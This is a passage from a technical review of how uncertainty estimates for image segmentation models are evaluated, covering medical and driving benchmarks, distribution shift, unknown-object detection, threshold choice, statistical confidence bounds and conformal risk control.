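|---|---|---|
| Detecting shifted images | Epistemic | Ensembles consistently above average |
| Choosing images to label next | Epistemic, except in the malignancy split | No consistent winner |
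| Detecting failures | Epistemic on lungs, aleatoric on streets | Ensembles, closely followed by test-time augmentation |
| Calibration after Platt scaling | Total | Dropout, and stochastic segmentation networks on lungs |
| Locating ambiguity | Aleatoric | Stochastic segmentation networks |

Total uncertainty was better than average at detecting failures on familiar data, which makes sense because both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can cause errors. The aleatoric measure had an advantage on the street data because large ambiguous regions were a major source of failure there. Most methods barely beat random selection at choosing images to label in the street data and the malignancy split.

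Kahl and colleagues recommend ensembles as the most robust option overall and call test-time augmentation a lightweight alternative. It is lightweight in training because it requires only one network. At prediction time, test-time augmentation needed 16 passes per scan on the lung data, compared with five for the ensemble, but only four passes per image on the street scenes.

They also warn that stochastic segmentation networks, the best at modelling ambiguity, are poor at detecting failures. How poor depends on the metric. On familiar street images, with predictive entropy summed over the image, the stochastic segmentation network had an AURC of 0.301 and the ensemble 0.240. But the network's average Dice score was also lower, at 0.655 against 0.719. Excess AURC was 0.064 against 0.050, so only about a fifth of the AURC gap comes from how the uncertainty scores rank the images.

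On the non-solid nodules, more of the gap came from the ordering, but how much depended on the aggregation rule. The AURC was 0.499 against 0.384 with the threshold rule and 0.408 against 0.371 with the patch rule. Both differences are imprecise because there were only 20 nodules. A network chosen because it reproduces the range of radiologists' outlines therefore needs a separate test before a hospital uses its uncertainty to select scans for review.

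### Radiologists who start from the same outline

Newer studies have collected more data with several annotators. *Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) describes a 2024 competition that used 90 abdominal CT scans. Three radiologists outlined the pancreas, liver and kidneys on each scan. Seven teams trained models, some using public data to help, and the organisers tested them on 60 of the scans.

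The three outlines aren't independent, because each radiologist followed shared guidelines to correct the same preliminary segmentation from TotalSegmentator, an automatic tool. Starting from this segmentation saves a great deal of work, and the guidelines remove disagreements about definitions, such as whether a blood vessel belongs to the liver. But if the software leaves out a piece of pancreas and all three radiologists overlook it, the reference shows complete agreement on a wrong label, and a model that is rightly uncertain there would score worse. Agreement in such a dataset can mean that the image is clear or that nobody changed the software's outline. Having one radiologist outline the organs in a few scans from scratch would give some idea of how often the second happens.

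#### What the challenge scored

CURVAS divides each scan into regions where the radiologists all agree and regions where they don't. It measures Dice and average confidence only where they agree. For calibration, it computes ECE against each radiologist's annotation separately and averages the three results. According to *TwinTrack* (2026), a follow-up challenge on tumours close to blood vessels uses the same averaging, with 50 bins.

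This average can favour an overconfident model. If two radiologists always include a strip of pixels in the organ and the third always leaves it out, a model that gives the strip a probability of 2/3 exactly matches the share of radiologists who include it. Its gaps against the three radiologists are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which average 0.44. A model that gives the strip a probability of 1 has gaps of 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. Pooling the three sets of labels before computing the gap would correctly rank the first model as better, with a gap of 0 against 0.33 for the second.

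The challenge also scored organ volume. It fitted a normal distribution to the three radiologists' volumes and compared its cumulative distribution $F$ with the model's volume $\hat v$, using the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(v) - \mathbf{1}[v \ge \hat v]\bigr)^2\,dv$$

A lower score is better. The model's volume estimate is the sum of its voxel probabilities, so 200 voxels with a probability of 0.5 and 100 voxels with a probability of 1 both give a volume of 100. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model's uncertainty about the volume is right, although it does account for the radiologists' uncertainty.

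None of the four scores directly measures whether uncertainty is higher where the radiologists disagree. This may help explain how a team that merged the three outlines into one before training came first in Dice, confidence and volume, and second in calibration. The best-calibrated model was instead retrained repeatedly on the separate annotators' labels. The challenge shows that a model can do well on multi-annotator data without learning from the disagreement, but not that discarding disagreement is better, because the differences between the top three teams weren't statistically significant on any score. Reporting NCC as well would have tested more directly whether the models' uncertainty matched the disagreement.

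Networks can also fail on structures that radiologists agree on. On one CURVAS scan with an abnormal kidney, none of the algorithms segmented the kidney properly. One model trained on several extra public datasets found part of it with fairly high confidence, and another that started from a pretrained network gave it some probability. Annotator disagreement can't serve as the reference for this kind of uncertainty, so a test also needs images that are unfamiliar in a known way.

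### Synthetic tissue with adjustable faults

Simulated images can be more realistic than spheres and still have exact labels. Franzen and colleagues built Arctique, a collection of 50,000 synthetic microscope images of colon tissue. They model the tissue in 3D, fill it with five types of cell, cut a virtual slice, stain it and render the result. Because a program places every cell, they know the true label of every pixel and can change one property of an image without changing the rest.

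They tested plain softmax, dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation with two kinds of label errors. In one experiment, they randomly switched cell types in the training labels. In another, they shifted, scaled, distorted or deleted the outlines of individual cells. As the errors became more common, accuracy fell and total uncertainty rose. Most of the uncertainty was aleatoric. This agrees with the theory, since random label errors resemble ambiguity that more images of the same kind wouldn't remove.

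The individual maps are less reassuring because they show high uncertainty at one kind of error but not another, a difference that an average over whole images would hide. When cells were consistently missing from the training labels, the network didn't learn to segment them, but its uncertainty was still high at those places, which could help someone find the missing labels. In densely packed tissue, though, the network merged neighbouring cells across the gaps between them, and the uncertainty map didn't show these errors.

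Franzen and colleagues then changed the images instead of the labels. When they gradually removed the stain from the cell nuclei, accuracy fell and uncertainty rose, as it should. When they added red blood cells and red stains, the networks misclassified the blood cells as eosinophils, a type of immune cell that also looks red. Accuracy fell significantly, but uncertainty hardly changed and was especially low in the areas with blood cells. The ensemble's uncertainty decreased slightly.

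This is a serious failure because the shift is simple and realistic, and because ensembles are usually the safest choice in other tests. The members had probably all learned the same shortcut, that red means eosinophil. Different starting weights don't prevent such a shared mistake, and because the members agree, the mutual information stays close to zero.

The result may not hold for every network. *Better than Average* uses the same blood-cell images but reports local increases in uncertainty at the blood cells, the opposite of what Franzen and colleagues saw. Its network had a different training setup, which might explain the discrepancy, but neither paper tests this. Comparing the two networks' uncertainty on the same slides, only at the blood cells, would show whether the training setup makes the difference.

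## Testing whether the results carry over to unfamiliar data

The networks that mistook red blood cells for eosinophils could still pass a test on ordinary slides. Finding such failures requires images that differ from the training data, either because conditions have changed or because they contain something the model has no class for.

A segmentation model may be used on images unlike its training data, such as foggy streets after training in clear weather, scans from a hospital's new scanner, or photographs after training on video-game scenes. Every pixel in these shifted images still has a correct label, so an evaluator can repeat the calibration and failure tests on them and compare the results with those on familiar images. The model, the aggregation rule and any temperature fitted on familiar images should stay fixed, because a hospital won't have labelled scans from a new scanner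 on the first day. The evaluator can also measure whether uncertainty distinguishes shifted images from familiar ones, although the model may still segment a shifted image well.

Unknown objects, such as a sofa on the road, require another test. The model can't label the sofa correctly, so the evaluator measures whether the sofa's pixels have higher uncertainty than those of the road and cars around it. A coarser version compares the mean uncertainty of whole images with and without an unknown object. It can easily miss small objects, since one that covers 1% of the image raises the mean by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

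### False alarms at 95% detection

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Researchers therefore often add the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. The evaluator sets the threshold $t$ so that 95% of unknown-object pixels lie above it and reports the share of ordinary pixels that also do:

$$P(u_{\text{unknown}} > t) = 0.95, \qquad \text{FPR@95} = P(u_{\text{known}} > t)$$

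Suppose an unknown object covers 20,000 of an image's 2 million pixels. With an FPR@95 of 13%, a threshold that flags 95% of the object's pixels (19,000) also flags about 257,000 ordinary ones, so 93% of the flagged pixels are false alarms.

FPR@95 can jump when the model assigns low uncertainty to a few of an unfamiliar object's pixels. If 4% of the object's pixels have lower uncertainty than everything else in the image and the rest have higher, AUROC is 0.96 and FPR@95 is 0%. If the share is 6%, AUROC falls only to 0.94, but FPR@95 rises to 100%. It therefore makes sense to report both metrics.

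### More robust networks, equally poor calibration

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, an early study of segmentation and uncertainty under natural shifts, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on two other datasets, IDD and ACDC. Cityscapes shows European streets by day, mostly in good weather. IDD shows streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain and snow and at night.

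Between Cityscapes and ACDC, the segmentation error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the newer networks, most of them transformers, and roughly tripled for older convolutional networks (ResNets). ECE rose about fortyfold for all of them. This ratio may exaggerate the change, because even a small absolute increase gives a large ratio when the starting value is small. For example, a rise from 0.003 to 0.12 is fortyfold. The sounder finding is that the newer networks segmented shifted images much better than the ResNets but were not clearly better calibrated.

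The ranking of the networks also changed with the data. The ResNets were best at giving wrong pixels lower confidence than correct ones on Cityscapes, but the newer networks were best on ACDC, so this test on Cityscapes would have been a poor guide to choosing a network for snow. Average confidence separated shifted images from familiar ones best for the smallest ResNet, and tended to separate them less well for networks with better mIoU. This isn't necessarily a defect, because higher confidence is justified when a network still segments a snowy street well.

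De Jorge and colleagues then tried to correct the calibration using only Cityscapes images. A single temperature helped little on the shifted images. Sorting the calibration images into 16 clusters, each with its own temperature, didn't help much either, unless the clusters included images from the new conditions. Local temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts a temperature for every pixel, worked much better. For some models, it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC images when both were tested on ACDC. It also improved the detection of misclassified pixels on ACDC.

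These networks are now old, but the problem remains. In 2026, Kirscher and colleagues tested their methods on images with added noise, blur, brightness changes, JPEG compression and fog. Ensembles improved the segmentations but did not reliably correct the calibration. Rescaling methods that are unaffected by adding a constant to all logits had a larger advantage than on clean images. On strongly corrupted street scenes, methods that could change the predicted class sometimes greatly reduced the Dice score.

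### The BRAVO challenge

The BRAVO challenge tested the same models on changed conditions and on unknown objects. It attracted nearly 100 submissions, which Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, scored on six test sets:

| Test set | Source | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real photographs | Fog, night, rain and snow |
| SMIYC | Real photographs | Objects rarely found on roads |
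| Raindrops | 500 altered Cityscapes images | Synthetic drops on the lens |
| Flares | 308 altered Cityscapes images | Synthetic light flares |
| Backgrounds | 329 altered Cityscapes images | Random backgrounds |
| Inserted objects | 656 altered Cityscapes images | Synthetic objects of 26 kinds |

Each entry received a semantic score for the known classes, which combines mIoU, ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. FPR@95 is one of the four, but here the correct pixels are the positives. A value of 38% means that a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct pixels also keeps 38% of the wrong ones. A second score combines AUROC, FPR@95 and the area under the precision-recall curve for unknown objects. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the semantic score $S$ and the unknown-object score $O$:

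$$\text{BRAVO index} = \frac{2SO}{S+O}$$

These are the best entries of the four teams that trained only on Cityscapes, with one of the organisers' baselines:

| Model | Semantic | Unknown objects | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear decoder | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PhyFea | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
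| Baseline, SegFormer-B5 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

PhyFea has the second-best semantic score but a very low index, because the index is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two parts. Across all submissions, the two scores had a correlation of −0.05, so segmenting known classes well in bad weather didn't predict success at finding unknown objects. A second track allowed training on up to seven driving datasets, but its winner, which also used the large pretrained backbone InternImage, reached only 62.6.

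The winning entry, by Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, added a single linear layer to DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a huge collection without labels, and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they also fine-tuned a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller labelled collection. The small DINOv2 model had an mIoU of 66.5, against 44.9 for the ImageNet model, and its FPR@95 for unknown objects was 20.2% against 38.6%. But its ECE was slightly worse, at 2.5% against 1.7%. Large-scale pretraining clearly helped with segmentation and unknown objects, but this comparison gives no evidence that it helped with calibration.

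The decoder also had a large effect. Replacing the linear layer with a Mask2Former decoder on the largest DINOv2 model lowered the FPR@95 for unknown objects from 15.3% to 4.5%, the best value in the team's comparison. But on known classes, the share of wrong pixels above the confidence threshold rose from 37.6% to 63.6%, and the index fell from 76.1 to 64.5.

One part of the ranking is questionable. The ensemble of three networks had an ECE of 52.7%, yet its confidence separated correct pixels from wrong ones at least as well as the winner's, with an AUROC of 92.5% against 91.4%. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's error rate, and a network with an mIoU of 73.9 gets most pixels right, so most of the ensemble's ECE must come from underconfidence. Simple rescaling could probably have corrected much of this. If the ensemble had matched the winner's ECE of 2%, its semantic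 score would have been roughly 74, higher than the winner's. It would still have lost overall because of the unknown objects.

Some entries also submitted confidence values that weren't probabilities of being right. PixOOD's score corresponds to a false positive rate on the training data, and the team stretched the lowest 5% of its range over 80% of the output scale so that the file format could store those values precisely. ECE is hard to interpret for such a score.

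### U-SEG: 39 ways of sampling against one plain pass

Smith and Ferrie, who had entered the ensemble in BRAVO, published a much broader comparison, *U-SEG*, in May 2026. It uses two driving datasets, Cityscapes (photographs) and VIPER (simulated scenes), and combines Mask2Former with three backbones, ResNet50, the transformer Swin-B, and DINOv2.

The extra predictions for each image come from Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation, earlier video frames or combinations of these, up to 20 predictions in all. Smith and Ferrie tested 39 configurations, including the single deterministic pass, with three random seeds. They covered semantic and panoptic segmentation on three tasks: ranking images by segmentation quality, calibration, and detecting images with an unknown object.

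Mask2Former's candidate objects have no fixed order, so the same car may be candidate 4 in one pass and candidate 21 in the next. *U-SEG* therefore matches candidates whose masks have the smallest Euclidean distance before averaging their predictions.

No combination of dataset and backbone gave repeatable gains over the single pass. The tasks also differed:

- For ranking images by the quality of their panoptic segmentation, the single pass was usually best. For semantic segmentation, test-time augmentation alone did about as well as any combination.
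- Sampling often improved the calibration of semantic segmentation, and this is where combining several sources helped most. Panoptic calibration varied much more, and in the worst case it was 100% worse than the baseline. For an error measure, that means twice the error.
- For detecting unknown objects, sampling often brought double-digit percentage gains.

The comparison slightly favours sampling in the two detection tasks. Smith and Ferrie report the best uncertainty measure and aggregation rule for each configuration, but had no held-out images on which to choose them. Sampling methods can use eleven measures, while a single pass can use only six because the others need several predictions. This advantage for sampling makes the baseline's success at ranking panoptic segmentations more convincing, but part of the gain on unknown objects may be luck.

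All these gains are relative to the baseline, so they do not show that performance fell sharply when networks trained on one dataset were tested on the other. Suppose a shift raises the baseline's AURC from 0.20 to 0.60 and dropout's from 0.18 to 0.54. Dropout is 10% better both times, although the average risk of the images it accepts has tripled.

Mismatched labels may explain part of the collapse. VIPER has separate classes for trees and other vegetation, while Cityscapes has only one. To test VIPER-trained networks on Cityscapes, Smith and Ferrie converted all vegetation in the Cityscapes reference to VIPER's "vegetation". A network that correctly labels a tree is then marked wrong, unless the evaluation also merges the network's outputs, which the paper doesn't mention. The same applies to vans, which Cityscapes labels as cars. The problem affects only tests of VIPER-trained networks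 on Cityscapes, but it could affect many pixels there because street scenes can contain a lot of trees.

#### Where DINOv2's advantage went

DINOv2 didn't dominate in *U-SEG* as it had in BRAVO, and it wasn't especially robust to the shift. Smith and Ferrie warn that they had trouble training it. On Cityscapes, their DINOv2 network reached an mIoU of 75.2, below the 77.4 of the much older ResNet50. Longer training, other starting weights and freezing most of the backbone didn't help. On ADE20K, which is more varied, a smaller DINOv2 network beat ResNet50 by 50.1 to 45.8. They conclude that Cityscapes and VIPER aren't varied enough.

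That can't be the whole explanation, because the BRAVO winners also fine-tuned DINOv2 on Cityscapes alone and got excellent segmentations. Even with a Mask2Former decoder, their largest model had an mIoU of 78.2 on the altered and bad-weather images. They used a version of the decoder adapted to this type of backbone, so the difference may come from the training recipe. Mask2Former itself may also have contributed, since *U-SEG* used it throughout and it made DINOv2's confidence on known classes much worse in BRAVO. *U-SEG* shows that a pretrained backbone doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates, but it isn't a fair test of how good they can be.

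#### An object with no past

One method aligns the predictions for earlier video frames with the current image and treats them as members of an ensemble. It detected unknown objects exceptionally well, but the test images were Cityscapes photographs with an object added only to the current frame. The earlier frames came from the original video and showed an empty road.

If the network confidently labels the added object "car" after labelling the same place "road" with equal confidence in the previous frame, the two predictions average to about half car and half road. That average has an entropy of about 1 bit, even though the network was confident about both frames. A sofa that had been on the road for a minute would appear in both frames and get the same wrong label twice, so the average would have almost no entropy.

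Smith and Ferrie recognise that the result is partly an artefact of the test. They found that using more earlier frames made detection worse, which fits this explanation. With five earlier frames, "car" makes up only a sixth of the average and the entropy drops to 0.65 bits.

A fair test would put the object into every frame, moving with the scene, or use real video. Adding an ordinary car to the last frame only would be a useful control. If the method flags the car as strongly as the unknown object, it is detecting sudden change, which may be useful to a driver but isn't the same as recognising an unfamiliar object. The same problem can arise in any test where the familiar and unfamiliar images also differ in ways the test isn't meant to study.

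### Can one shift stand in for another?

No test set can contain the shift that nobody thought of, so researchers hope that the shifts they can test will be informative about the rest. BRAVO offers some evidence on this. Vu and colleagues calculated how closely the submissions' scores on one test set correlated with their scores on another:

| | Real rain | Real night | Real unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
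| Real fog | 0.92 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Real snow | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic raindrops | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic flares | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Random backgrounds | 0.94 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Inserted objects | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The models rank in much the same order in fog, rain and snow, but their ranking at night is less predictable. Tests with light flares or random backgrounds predicted results in real rain better than tests with synthetic raindrops did, so a synthetic shift that looks like the real one isn't necessarily the best substitute.

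The near-zero correlations for unknown objects are partly due to a difference in metrics, since the real unknown-object set counts only towards the unknown-object score and the weather images only towards the semantic score. The inserted objects count towards both, which may be why they correlate with everything. Some teams also submitted several variants, so the submissions weren't independent.

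Even a correlation of 0.97 describes only how the models rank, and it would stay the same if every model lost 30 points between rain and snow. The ranking of uncertainty methods can also change between similar conditions. On Cityscapes images with artificial rain, Landgraf and colleagues found that test-time augmentation had the best mIoU and calibration of the methods they tested, and better uncertainty scores than plain softmax. With artificial fog, it again had the best mIoU, but its calibration and uncertainty were notably worse, and a deep sub-ensemble had the best uncertainty scores.

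Results on a benchmark shift can therefore help researchers choose a model for similar conditions, but they can't predict the error rate under a different shift. A more informative test is to choose the method using some shifts, such as fog and flares, and then test it once on a shift that played no part in the choice, such as night. Even then, researchers can only test shifts they have thought of. Testing on images of faded cell nuclei, for example, would not have revealed that red blood cells cause confident errors.

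### Models that take clicks, phrases and class names

Some recent models have no fixed list of classes. Promptable models such as SAM2 outline whatever a user clicks on, and open-vocabulary models take class names as text. People use them on many kinds of images, so their behaviour on unfamiliar data matters even more.

SAM2 gives each mask a single confidence score, which can't show which part of an outline is doubtful. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) replaced SAM2's mask decoder with a Bayesian one that produces an uncertainty map. They trained it on one video dataset and tested it on 23 others, including scientific images and first-person video. The share of patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain (PAvPU) fell from 86.9% on the training domain to an average of 55.4%, and ranged from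 9.0% to 99.7% on individual datasets.

They call 55.4% barely above chance, which they put at about 50%. But PAvPU has no fixed chance level, since even a map that flags nothing scores well when most patches are accurate. They also used fixed uncertainty thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so if uncertainty rises everywhere on a new dataset, PAvPU can fall sharply even though the map still ranks pixels well. The 9.0% probably means the map flagged nearly every correct patch, which is excessive caution rather than overconfidence.

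Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on images with altered colours and shapes. This raised the average PAvPU on the new datasets to 63.7%, but lowered it to 81.6% on the training domain. ECE on the new datasets improved only from 0.123 to 0.117. The AUROC for wrong pixels was 0.81, so ranking pixels by uncertainty still separated wrong ones from correct ones fairly well. *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (2025), which compares four uncertainty methods for the same family of models across several domains, also reports that uncertainty aligns strongly with errors. The evidence so far suggests that the size of the uncertainty values is less reliable on new data than their order.

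SAM 3, the next model in the family, searches an image for a concept that the user names. According to *SAM 3* (2025), its confidence in an object is the product of two scores, one for whether the concept is present anywhere in the image and one for the object itself. A confidence of 0.18 could come from a presence score of 0.2 and an object score of 0.9, if the object is well located but the concept's presence is in doubt. It could also come from a presence score of 0.9 and an object score of 0.2, if the image does contain the concept but the object is a poor candidate.

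*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that SAM 3 locates camouflaged objects and edges, but that low presence scores then suppress the detections. In *TAG* (2026), the best of several corrections to the presence score gave a panoptic quality of 39.6 on ADE20K, and adding a change to how text guides the segmentation raised this by 7.3 points. Because the presence score can be the weak part, an evaluator should test it and the score it multiplies separately, as well as their product.

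Adding class names to an open-vocabulary model can make its calibration fail even if the images stay the same. If "car" has a logit of 2 and "road" has 0, softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.88. Adding the name "taxi", also with a logit of 2, lowers this to 0.47. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, tested this with an annotation tool that offers several plausible labels per pixel. They set a score threshold with 150 class names so that the tool would miss the true label on at most 10% of pixels on average. After the vocabulary grew to 845 names, CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP models missed it on 13.8% to 15.4% of pixels, while SED offered 8.8 labels per pixel when 5.3 would have been enough.

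The outputs showed little sign of the problem. In one CAT-Seg model, the average number of labels per pixel rose from 1.91 to 2.16, but meeting the target would have required 3.47. A step that keeps only the 256 highest-scoring names in each part of the image caused much of the problem. Removing that step from a smaller version of CAT-Seg lowered the miss rate from 15.9% to 7.7%.

Munim and colleagues score each name against a fixed list of reference names, so adding other names no longer changes its score. The converted models met the target at every vocabulary size tested, but with 845 names, one of them took four times as long as a normal pass.

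## What the tests can and cannot justify before deployment

Scores such as ECE and AURC help researchers compare methods, but a hospital or a carmaker needs a rule that turns each uncertainty value into an action. For example, a radiologist might check every scan with an uncertainty value above 0.3. Once a team has settled on a rule, it can measure on new images how many errors the rule misses and how much extra work it creates.

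### Choosing a threshold

Which errors to count depends on how the uncertainty estimate will be used. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a radiologist, the important error is a bad segmentation that nobody checks. If a car slows down when it is uncertain about the road ahead, the team has to weigh missed obstacles against needless braking. Even false alarms on only 0.1% of frames come to 36 an hour at ten frames per second. If a clinician looks at the uncertainty map while correcting an outline, the team should measure the errors left after correction, which depend on the clinician as well as the map.

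The team also has to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures it can tolerate. The threshold for failure should be based on the intended use, for example a tumour volume error large enough to change the treatment, rather than on a round-number Dice score.

With calibrated failure probabilities, the costs of the two mistakes give a threshold directly. Let $c$ be the cost of checking a scan and $C$ the cost of a failure that nobody notices. If checking always catches the failure, it is worthwhile when the failure probability $q$ satisfies

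$$q > \frac{c}{C}$$

If a check takes 5 minutes and an unnoticed failure does as much harm as 100 lost minutes, the hospital should check every scan with a failure probability above 5%.

Without calibrated probabilities, the team can try several thresholds on labelled images and keep the one that works best. As with rescaled confidence, it then needs a second set of images for the test. Suppose the second set has 400 scans:

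| | Accepted | Sent to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good segmentation | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Failed segmentation | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

In this example, 5% of the segmentations are failures, and the threshold defers all of them to the radiologist. The team has to report the share of deferred scans next to this result, because a threshold that defers every scan would also catch every failure. Here the radiologist checks a quarter of the scans, and the segmentation is fine in four out of five of those.

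### How much 300 scans can show

No failures in 300 scans doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the scans are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The test is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% among accepted scans. When no failures occur, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of accepted scans, so showing a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 of them. A single failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

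Independence is a strong assumption. If the 300 scans come from 100 patients with three scans each, and a patient's scans always fail or succeed together, there are only 100 independent observations and the bound is 3%.

Pixels are much further from independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two randomly chosen pixels in the same image. An image with $m$ pixels then gives as much information about the average error rate as this many independent pixels:

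$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

An image with 250,000 pixels and a correlation of 0.01 between them has about as much information as 100 independent pixels. A test on 300 such images therefore has 75 million pixels but only as much information as about 30,000 independent ones, and a higher-resolution camera would hardly change that. A confidence interval that treats every pixel as independent would be about 50 times too narrow.

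Bootstrapping by patient gives a confidence interval that allows for the similarity between images of the same patient. The evaluator draws patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many patients as the original, keeping all of each patient's images together, and recomputes the metric. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For driving data, the evaluator draws whole drives instead, because successive frames are nearly the same picture. To compare two methods, the evaluator has to use the same draws for both and should compute the interval for the difference between them.

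The bootstrap doesn't work for the 300 scans above. They contain no failures, so every resample contains none either, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The exact calculation still gives an upper limit above 0.

#### Intervals for medical images

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well such intervals work in practice. They used 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks and another 19 on each of 12 classification tasks. For each combination, they estimated a distribution from the real results, treated it as the truth and drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it. They could then count how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

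The simple bootstrap described above, known as the percentile method, was the most robust overall, but it was too optimistic for very small test sets. With ten images, bootstrap intervals for the mean Dice score contained the true value only 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the standard interval based on Student's t distribution. The difference soon disappeared with more images. A more elaborate bootstrap, BCa, was often slightly better for means but failed badly for medians, where its intervals became less reliable as the test set grew.

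The number of images needed for a precise result varied widely. In a typical case, an interval 0.05 wide took about 250 images for the mean Dice score and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over classes. The interval for AUROC was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 images. For a quarter of the segmentation results, fewer than 50 images were enough.

Detecting failed segmentations is a classification problem, because each segmentation either failed or didn't. A test set that measures the average Dice score well may therefore be far too small to compare two uncertainty scores by AUROC. André and colleagues cite a survey of segmentation papers from a 2023 conference, where the median test set had 62 cases. Their experiments didn't include ECE or AURC, so the sample sizes above may not apply to those metrics.

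### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The bound for the 300 scans applies to a threshold the team has already chosen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing the threshold so that an average loss stays below a target. The method works for any model, even one with badly calibrated confidence.

The method needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more conservative as it rises, and a loss for each image that can't exceed some value $B$. For $n$ labelled calibration images, let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss. The method chooses the least conservative setting that satisfies

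$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. For a system that defers uncertain scans, the loss could be 1 if it accepts a failed segmentation and 0 otherwise, so $B$ is 1. With 99 scans and a target of 0.10, the condition becomes $0.99\hat R + 0.01 \le 0.10$. The calibration risk must be at most 0.091, which allows 9 accepted failures among the 99 scans.

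The extra term $B/(n+1)$ accounts for the next scan. Its loss is unknown, so the method assumes the worst possible value and requires the average over all 100 scans to meet the target. If the scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the next scan is no more likely than any other to have a high loss. Its expected loss is therefore no higher than the target.

A strict target needs a minimum number of images even if the model makes no mistakes. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives this minimum as

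$$n \ge \frac{B}{\alpha}-1$$

When the maximum loss is 1, conformal risk control can meet a 1% target with 99 calibration images if none of them has any loss. For the same 99 images, the earlier calculation gives an upper 95% bound of 3%. The results differ because the 95% bound allows for an unlucky calibration sample, while conformal risk control guarantees only that the expected loss, averaged over possible calibration samples, is at most 1%.

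Angelopoulos and colleagues tested masks for polyps, growths in the bowel, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels on average. Lowering the probability threshold made the masks larger. They calibrated the threshold on 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The average share of pixels missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the share was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images, but a hospital calibrates only once and can't count on getting the average.

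#### Losses that can rise

The guarantee also requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more conservative. The share of missed polyp pixels meets this condition, since enlarging a mask can't make it miss more. But the failure rate among accepted scans can rise under a stricter threshold. If a system accepts ten scans, one of them a failure, and a stricter threshold defers five of the good ones, the rate rises from 10% to 20%.

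The example with 99 scans avoids the problem by dividing accepted failures by all scans, including deferred ones. This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because if a hospital accepts only half its scans, accepted failures that make up 10% of all scans are 20% of the accepted ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the original method can miss its target by almost any amount if the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for some procedures even when the loss can rise, and applies them to selective image classification and the overlap of tumour masks. A team that wants to limit the failure rate among accepted scans needs a method of this kind.

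#### Which error to limit

An average loss of 10% could mean that every mask misses a tenth of the tumour, or that one mask in ten misses the tumour completely and the others are perfect. Some related methods instead limit how often the loss on a single image exceeds a tolerance. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, shrink a polyp mask until the proportion of false positives stays below the tolerance with high probability. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) keeps the share of lesion voxels that a mask misses below a tolerance with high probability.

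A guarantee that limits only one kind of error can make the other much worse. A mask that covers the whole image meets any target for missed tumour voxels, but it also labels all the healthy tissue as tumour. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), fine-tuning a polyp segmentation network to account for the guarantee lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average. Any report of such a guarantee should also include the error it doesn't limit.

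### An average that hides the dangerous errors

Even when a guarantee is correct, the system can fail for a particular group. If 10% of a hospital's scans are of children, an average loss of 40% for children and about 6.7% for adults still meets an overall target of 10%.

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* shows the problem for different parts of an image. Its system leaves the segmentation unchanged and highlights pixels that a second network predicts are likely to be wrong. Conformal risk control sets how many pixels to highlight, and the loss is the share of wrong pixels that are not highlighted. The paper tests this on photographs of skin lesions and on breast ultrasound images.

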